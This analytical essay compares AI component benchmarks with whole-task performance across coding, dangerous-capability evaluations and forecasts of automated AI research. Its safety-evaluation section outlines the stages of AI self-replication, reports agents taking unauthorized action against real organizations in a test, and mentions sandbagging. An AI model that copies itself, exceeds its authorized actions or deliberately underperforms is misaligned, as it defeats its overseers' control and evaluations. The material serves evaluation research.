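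In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses METR's data and general benchmark scores to extrapolate a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He finds that OpenAI's own results give a horizon 133 times shorter, about 12 minutes. The gap is a serious reason for caution about forecasts based on time horizons, but the ratio exaggerates how weak the agents are. An agent that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is clearly useful for more than 12 minutes of work. The 80% horizon is so short because agents fail many short tasks for reasons other than length. Some of these tasks may depend on knowledge that the agent was never given, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some may be impossible.

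In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But OpenAI believes that by September it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

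### Would maintainers accept the code?

Code that passes a project's tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests.

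Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems, and does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

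It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when METR counts only models that were the best of their time. All five models are also old now.

### More code than finished software

Even accepted code has to go into a release before people can use it, and coding is only part of the work on a release. Suppose that coding takes a share s of the time, and that AI makes coding three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by this factor:

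1 / (1 − s + s/3)

If programmers spend a third of their time coding and the rest on work such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, then coding three times as fast would produce only about 29% more releases, even if the agents made no mistakes. But releases could also lag behind coding because much of the extra code was poor and needed rework, or because it went into projects that nobody finished.

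These explanations are hardest to separate in code review. The software company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams came to rely more on AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the median review took more than five times as long and that incidents per proposed change more than tripled. Longer reviews are partly an organizational problem, since the same reviewers have more to read. The incidents suggest that the code also got worse, though some may have happened because overloaded reviewers missed bugs. Faros sells tools for measuring developers' work, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

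The division probably depends on how well the job is specified. Bun had a complete specification, thorough tests and an engineer who could decide to merge. With so few organizational obstacles, the agents' new version was running in Claude Code about five weeks after the tests passed. The agents in Epoch AI's trial fell short even though nobody had to release or sell anything, so most of the gap must come from the agents or their instructions.

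People working with agents can also get a lot of code accepted. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of Codex, its programming agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, so they are approximate.

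### What an overall score hides

Whole-task scores can overstate what agents can do. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers also cannot tell from these scores what to fix. When an agent fails a benchmark task, the fault may lie in the model, the harness, the instructions or the test, and the score is the same in every case. Finding the cause by changing one component at a time is slow because a single task can take hours to run.

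They support this with results from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.8% of the tasks in one company's harness and 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model was the same, so the difference came from the harness, and changing the model would not have fixed the cause of the lower score.

They want benchmarks to report which harness and environment each agent used, include at least one run that changes something other than the model, and score the components separately. All of them work at Tessl, a company with products for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to everything around the model. But the harness results don't depend on their argument.

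The overall score would still be needed alongside separate scores, because testing each agent alone would not have revealed that the agents working on Bun erased each other's changes.

### Why the lag was short

Five features of programming help explain the speed. They also reinforce one another.

**Software agents can be tested quickly and repeatedly.** METR's standard evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. DARPA's robot teams got two runs each at the Finals, after 18 months of preparation. When a programming agent fails, the developer loses some computing time and can start another attempt at once.

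**Checks are automatic.** A compiler or test suite can reject a faulty program within minutes, whereas a wrong date in a chain of office tasks can pass through every stage unnoticed. Many mistakes in Bun's code produced an error message that gave the file and line. Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools showed that agents handle such explicit errors much better than plausible wrong values.

**Errors are usually reversible.** Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so an agent can usually undo a bad change. This makes a low success rate tolerable. Repeated attempts can make a robot's demonstration video misleading, but a software developer can discard failed attempts without harm and keep a successful one, provided a test reliably identifies it. Once the software is running, however, an error that deletes customers' data may be as permanent as a physical crash.

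Software agents work through code, error messages and instructions, all of which are text that language models already handle. A robot, by contrast, has to turn camera images into positions and positions into forces, and each conversion can introduce errors that a test of the separate parts would miss.

**Models can train on whole tasks.** In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and developers reward the attempts that succeed. With automatic checks, they can reward a finished bug fix rather than a single well-written function. The model also practices working from its own earlier mistakes, which component training leaves out. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. It warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

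All five features occur together in programming, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed. Robotics is a partial comparison, because simulators also give robot developers cheap trials and reversible errors. But success in simulation is a less reliable check, and some bugs survived simulation before the DARPA Finals. A test suite runs the actual program, so a pass is direct evidence about the finished product, at least for the behavior the tests cover.

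## Safety evaluations that test dangerous capabilities in parts

Developers can let a programming agent attempt a whole task hundreds of times because its failures do little harm. Tests of dangerous capabilities are different because an agent could do harm by succeeding, for example by breaking into company networks, copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, or helping a beginner make a dangerous virus. Governments and AI companies want to know whether a model can do these things before it becomes widely available, and they mostly find out by testing parts of each task.

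### Why evaluators don't test the whole

Evaluators cannot responsibly ask beginners to make a dangerous virus and count how many succeed. A serious attack on a computer network can take experts days or weeks, and the only fully realistic target is a real organization.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access during a simulated cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

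End-to-end tests of a dangerous capability also give little warning, because every model scores zero until one succeeds. Scores on tests of the component skills can rise for years before that.

### What a missing part rules out

If a capability requires a certain part and a system can't do that part, the system doesn't have the capability. Evaluators can conclude this without knowing how the other parts combine.

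Passing the test for every part proves much less, because good parts can still fail when they have to work together. Evaluators can then say only that they haven't ruled out the capability. For example, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level of cyber risk above "High". That was a reason for precautions, but it didn't show that the model had reached that level.

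A system that lacks one of the capabilities needed for a dangerous task could still complete it if a person supplied the missing part or the agent found a shortcut that made it unnecessary. In AISI's July exercise, agents looked for routes that the testers had not intended.

It also fails if the test didn't draw out the system's full ability. In one experiment in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a harness raised a model's score on cyber exercises by nearly 10 percentage points. Models can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI confirmed that some models can do this when told to, but as of the report, researchers had not caught a model doing it on its own.

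A few failed attempts don't show that a model can never succeed. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a 5% success rate could be dangerous, because an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Inferring that a system can do a whole task because it passed the test for every part requires a different assumption, that the evaluators' list of parts is complete. If they left out a necessary part, the system could pass every test and still be unable to do the task.

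### RepliBench and self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests abilities that an AI agent would need to copy itself to new computers without human help. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the computers, and keeping it there.

AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models tested by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves and maintain access. AISI concluded that these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions.

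That conclusion depends on the weak late stages, which the 60% average hides. Suppose that replication had four necessary stages with an average success rate of 60%:

| Success at each stage | Average | Product estimate | Highest possible success for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| 95%, 95%, 25%, 25% | 60% | 6% | 25% |

An evaluator who wants to rule out replication should therefore look at the lowest score among the necessary stages. But "struggled" could still include some successes, so the late-stage results made replication unlikely without strictly ruling it out.

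The list of parts is also hard to complete. AISI notes that a real system would have to do several of these things in sequence while remaining undetected. That last requirement applies to the whole sequence, so an agent could pass each stage separately and still leave a trail that people would notice over several days.

RepliBench's tasks are simpler than the real actions, so a model that passes them may still fail at the real ones. A failure is better evidence that a model lacks the ability, provided that it had enough time, tools and computing power. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its results can't rule out replication by the much stronger models of December 2026.

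### Isolated cyber exercises and whole networks

AISI tests hacking with isolated exercises, which each test a specific skill, and with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level isolated exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time and became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from The Decoder and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos'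 hacking powers* (2026).

| Model | Results reported in 2026 | Isolated expert exercises | Completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | not given | never (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 73% | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 71.4% | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | not given | 6 of 10 |

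By July the most capable models had finished the range in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

With so few runs, the improvement from three to six completions could be luck. Two equally good versions would produce a gain at least that large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

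Multiplying the isolated scores would have badly underestimated how often the model completes the whole task. A model with a 73% chance of success at each of 32 steps would finish about one run in 24,000, but Mythos Preview finished three in ten. If the steps were independent, a 30% completion rate would require about 96% success per step. Most steps are probably easier than an expert exercise, and an agent in a long run may be able to retry a step that fails. A component test that is harder than the matching part of the real task can make the full capability look much further away than it is.

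Failing a range can be just as hard to interpret. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before it. Its failure therefore gave almost no information about its skill with that equipment. Gold inputs would have helped, for example if AISI had started some runs just after the office section.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, matched models released four months earlier on isolated exercises. On the range The Last Ones, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it draws on few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for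 one step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), which suggests a true success rate of at least 78% on this range.

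That rate may not carry over to real networks. Zorz (2026) gives several reasons in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The goal was narrow, and the network was small and had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

A defender can make AI attackers considerably less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks. When an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 defended two of the networks, it fully contained the attack on one. On the other, the attackers took three times as long to break in and compromised 45% fewer machines. An attack on an undefended network is therefore still a component test in one respect, because the target doesn't respond.

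### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models can't do most laboratory work by themselves, so biology evaluators often measure how much a model helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Both groups could use the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main outcome was success at three core tasks.

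| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual completion | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completing the core tasks was not statistically significant. The difference in growing cells fell just short of significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

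Models from that period looked far more capable on written tests. AISI found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly because they scored well on biology benchmarks.

Laboratory work requires asking the right questions, recognizing wrong answers and carrying out procedures by hand. A beginner may be unable to do any of these, even with a model that can answer an expert's questions. The models also made mistakes, particularly in one of the core tasks, where they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand.

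The trial can't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than none, but a very large one is unlikely.

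AISI's own studies were more favorable to the models. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable experimental plan when they used AI rather than the internet alone. This is compatible with the trial, because writing a plan is a smaller part of the job than carrying it out. But AISI also found that beginners who used a model more were more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. The disagreement is hard to resolve because AISI has published few details of its laboratory studies.

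The trial measures people using AI, so it provides little evidence of what an autonomous agent could do with laboratory equipment. The argument from a missing part does not apply to it either, because none of the core tasks was impossible for a beginner. Nine participants completed them, five without AI.

Even the trial's test of the whole process consisted of separate tasks. Participants did not have to combine them into a single workflow, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The completion rates therefore probably overstate how often beginners could do the entire job. However, newer models and more practiced users could do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

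### Discounts that are too small or too large

Evaluators who have only component scores have to discount them when estimating the danger of the whole. In the biology trial, experts discounted too little. They expected AI to raise completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points, but it produced no measurable increase. They also overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI, so only some of their error was about the models.

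A false alarm can lead a company to withhold a model that would have helped doctors or security teams, and can lead people to ignore the next warning. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes some skeptics' argument that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But two models with similar scores could both be dangerous. AISI's tests support a middle position, since Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

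Discounting too much can be worse, because a company may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and defenders have less time to prepare. In its report on models released up to October 2025, AISI found that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. They rarely passed the second and third stages of one range, even when AISI scored each stage separately. Mythos Preview finished a different range the following April, when someone could reasonably have inferred from the earlier results that a complete attack was still years away. AISI also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

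The two fields may differ because of who does the work. In a cyber range, the agent carries out every step itself through software and can quickly see whether it worked. In the laboratory trial, a beginner had to interpret what the model said and do the work by hand. Component scores may therefore overstate overall capability less for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, although two cases can't establish a general rule.

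A missing part also rules out a capability only until models improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Suppose a model lacks a necessary part because it can't yet complete tasks eight times as long as it can now. Reaching that length would take three doublings, which is two years at the first rate but only about 14 months at the second. An evaluator who relied on the first estimate and planned to test again after 18 months would be about four months late if the second were correct.

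## How forecasters have allowed for integration, and how they fared

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test what a model can do now, while forecasters try to predict when a system will do a whole job. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how many months or years it will take to get from good component scores to that system. One group published an itemized version of its estimate, so others can check the reasoning.

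### From a research benchmark to a superhuman coder

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first big milestone, a *superhuman coder*, would arrive. Such a system could do any coding task at a leading AI company 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing power would be enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

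Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic research-engineering tasks. They first forecast when an agent would roughly match what the best human could do in eight hours on five of these tasks. Their trend line reached this level in 2026. They then listed what would still separate that agent from a superhuman coder and estimated the size of each gap. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

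| Gap | What the system must do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do so in files totaling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Do so without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Work across several codebases that interface with each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
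| Specialization | Work on AI companies' actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Work 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Cross any gaps the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model assumes that AI will speed up its own development. At the midpoint of Lifland's estimates, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.17 times as fast when an agent masters RE-Bench, and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of overall progress and computing power for the other half, so the overall pace rises from about 1.1 to 4.75 times that of 2024. If it rises smoothly, 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace would take about 21 months.

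Lifland gave a wide range of dates for when AI would master the benchmark, with late 2026 near the middle. Counting from then, the superhuman coder would arrive in the second half of 2028. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to after 2050. In May 2025 Lifland moved the median to March 2030, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research.

Each milestone includes the earlier ones, so each estimate covers only the extra time needed to reach that milestone once a system can do everything above it in the table. The forecasters therefore didn't have to assume the gaps were independent, just as using conditional success rates avoids assuming that the stages of a job are independent.

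The forecasters gave one of their smallest estimates to parallel projects, the gap most directly about interfaces. Lifland reasoned that an agent able to do very long tasks in large codebases would already have most of the necessary skills. The forecasters disagreed much more about feedback. FutureSearch noted that agents consulted RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. An agent that relies so heavily on the testers' score may do much worse without one.

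No superhuman coder existed by December 2026, but events have tested some of the gaps. The Bun rewrite of May 2026 came close to what the first two gaps require, since agents translated more than 500,000 lines with a full test suite. But an engineer supervised them, and one success can't establish the 80% reliability that Lifland and Jurkovic specified. The feedback gap looks harder to cross, because Kinniment and colleagues still found models weaker at work that needs judgment and can't be checked quickly.

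### Gaps that nobody listed

Critics object that people are bad at working out what a job requires, so forecasters keep finding new gaps after machines cross the old ones. A defender of the forecast replied that earlier benchmarks fell more obviously short of the real job, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess.

Lifland allowed only 5.5 months for overlooked gaps, compared with 37 months for the named ones. If the overlooked gaps were as large as the named ones, the total would be 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's total. With the same speedup from AI, the longer total would delay the superhuman coder by about 15 months. Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, reports that the group expected the superhuman coder in 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. These dates also allow for factors outside the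 model.

Another criticism concerns the curve for time horizons, the length of task an agent can complete. The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon would therefore become infinite in under four years, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Lifland replies that this kind of growth is less plausible at short horizons, and the May 2025 version makes such growth more likely as horizons lengthen. The assumption also matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps method than in Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, which extends the trend in time horizons.

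The *AI 2027* team later built a model that forecasts an "automated coder" by combining three methods, which each author weights separately. A 2026 update uses evidence on how much AI already speeds up research and on AI companies' revenue. Both kinds of evidence come from systems in use, so they reflect some of the integration problems that a benchmark leaves out. But they measure people and AI working together, and a company could earn a lot from an assistant that never becomes able to work alone.

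The team estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, a milestone the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive three to ten months late. Todd (2026) repeats the 70% to 90% figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

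### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

An older survey, published in January 2024, appears to contain a very large allowance for integration. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Futures of Intelligence (2026) gives the median dates as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

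Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference, because both questions were about feasibility. Integration could explain some of it. A machine might be able to read a scan, choose a treatment and operate, yet still fail as a surgeon because it couldn't move reliably from one task to the next.

But machines that could do *every* task better than people could also do the work of integration, such as testing interfaces and repairing faults. And if an occupation counts as one large task, the first milestone already includes the second. It is hard to see why such machines would need another seven decades to reach the second.

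The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Before answering, researchers who got the occupation question considered when machines could do particular occupations, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The difference was also 104 years in the previous survey, 35 years more than in this one. A real delay would not shrink that much in one year, so the survey is poor evidence about how long integration takes.

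Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't show that any one researcher was inconsistent. It would be better to ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference between their answers.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated it most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

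The last column of the table classifies each measure by how close it comes to a whole job.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | A component |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contest problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | A component |
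| Length of software tasks completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Whole tasks, but self-contained ones |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (researchers' median) | September 2026 | A whole proof, for a question people posed |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | People and AI together |
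| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Sales |
| Economic output and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects | Whole jobs, and adoption |

Forecasters made their largest errors on problems whose answers are easy to check. Most were right on the last measure, which is the closest to whole jobs. This fits a long integration lag, but slow adoption could produce the same result even if working agents already existed.

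In mathematics, forecasters overestimated how much integration would delay progress. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, the same month that FrontierMath scores reached 94%. But a mathematical proof has few of the interfaces that cause trouble elsewhere, and the system didn't have to decide which question was worth asking.

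The six misses in the table are also not six independent pieces of evidence. Todd says a big reason his own early forecasts were too low was uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. If other forecasters made the same mistake, it would have affected every measure driven by the same models. Todd was also scoring some of his own forecasts, some of them informal, though he reports being wrong about several.

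Software horizons grew somewhat faster than Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. The two forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and expected it to double about every four and a half months. It reached three hours by April 2026, which implies a doubling time of less than four months. The first gap on their list has therefore been closing at least as fast as they expected, but this does little to help estimate the gaps that involve vague goals or missing feedback.

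### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

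The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, because those are redacted too.

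There are still reasons to take it seriously. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The result also surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

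Anthropic's own warning threshold is the point at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed that threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The study combines component and whole-task evidence. The main published measure is an index of benchmark scores, mostly from tasks with clear answers. But how fast those scores rise depends on the entire research organization, including the people who choose experiments and fix what breaks. The doubling is therefore evidence about the whole process, but people still work alongside the AI in that process.

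How much of the researchers' work would AI have to do to double the overall pace? In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, makes a rough estimate in three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
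2. Finding better algorithms requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If every part of the work is necessary and done in sequence, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the parts AI doesn't speed up took at most 10% of the original time. So either AI already speeds up nearly all of a researcher's job, well beyond writing code, or the true speedup is less than tenfold. Cotra says the number could plausibly be substantially higher or lower than ten.

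Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). This figure comes closer to measuring autonomous work than a benchmark score does, but the company decides what counts as leading.

### Full automation soon or around 2040?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where machines have advanced fastest. A company can test a new training method by measuring whether the model improves, without needing a theory of why. Persistence and the ability to combine known ideas may therefore be enough, even if AI is still bad at asking deep questions.

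Kokotajlo adds that automated research would help remove the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, such as their need for so much training data. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

Todd extended Anthropic's figures on the growth in work led by Claude and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, which also suggests a short lag. But the first quarter of the work may be the easiest, as it was for self-driving cars, where rare failures took longer to remove than common ones.

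Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil doubted that better software alone could keep accelerating AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. Such a feedback loop might run out before it produced years of progress in a few months. Erdil put the chance of AI abilities exploding past those of any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

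Erdil expects impressive demonstrations of components soon, but expects full automation to take more than a decade. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim is partly about adoption, so it could be true even if the integration lag were short.

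Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different end points. Automating AI research requires a system that works mostly through software, inside companies that built it and can change their procedures to suit it. Full automation also includes the jobs of nurses, electricians and everyone else whose work is harder to check or simulate. Integration could be fairly quick for AI research, as it was for programming, but slower for many other jobs, as it was for driving.

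The two sides also differ over how quickly AI will gain abilities it still lacks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models can't automate all white-collar work, partly because they lack basic learning abilities. If many jobs require an employee who learns from experience, a necessary component is missing and the integration lag for those jobs has not begun. Erdil's 14 years would then include time to develop that component as well as integrate it. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to develop it soon after they take over AI research.

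## How much to discount a component result

Integration lags range from too short to measure, for attacks on simulated computer networks, to 13 years, for driverless taxis. The table gives a lag or delay for cases where the whole system eventually worked, and a shortfall for cases where somebody tested the parts and the whole at about the same time.

| Case | What worked first | What happened with the whole | Lag or shortfall | Main cause |
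|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Driving among other cars on a closed course, 2007 | Public driverless taxis, 2020 | 13 years | Rare events |
| Disaster robots | Separate tasks, 2013 | Three robots finished an easier course with operators' help, 2015 | 18 months with help, still open without it | Robots couldn't find and identify objects |
| Ariane 5 | An inertial unit that had flown on Ariane 4 | First flight failed, 1996 | Rocket lost | A velocity limit nobody checked |
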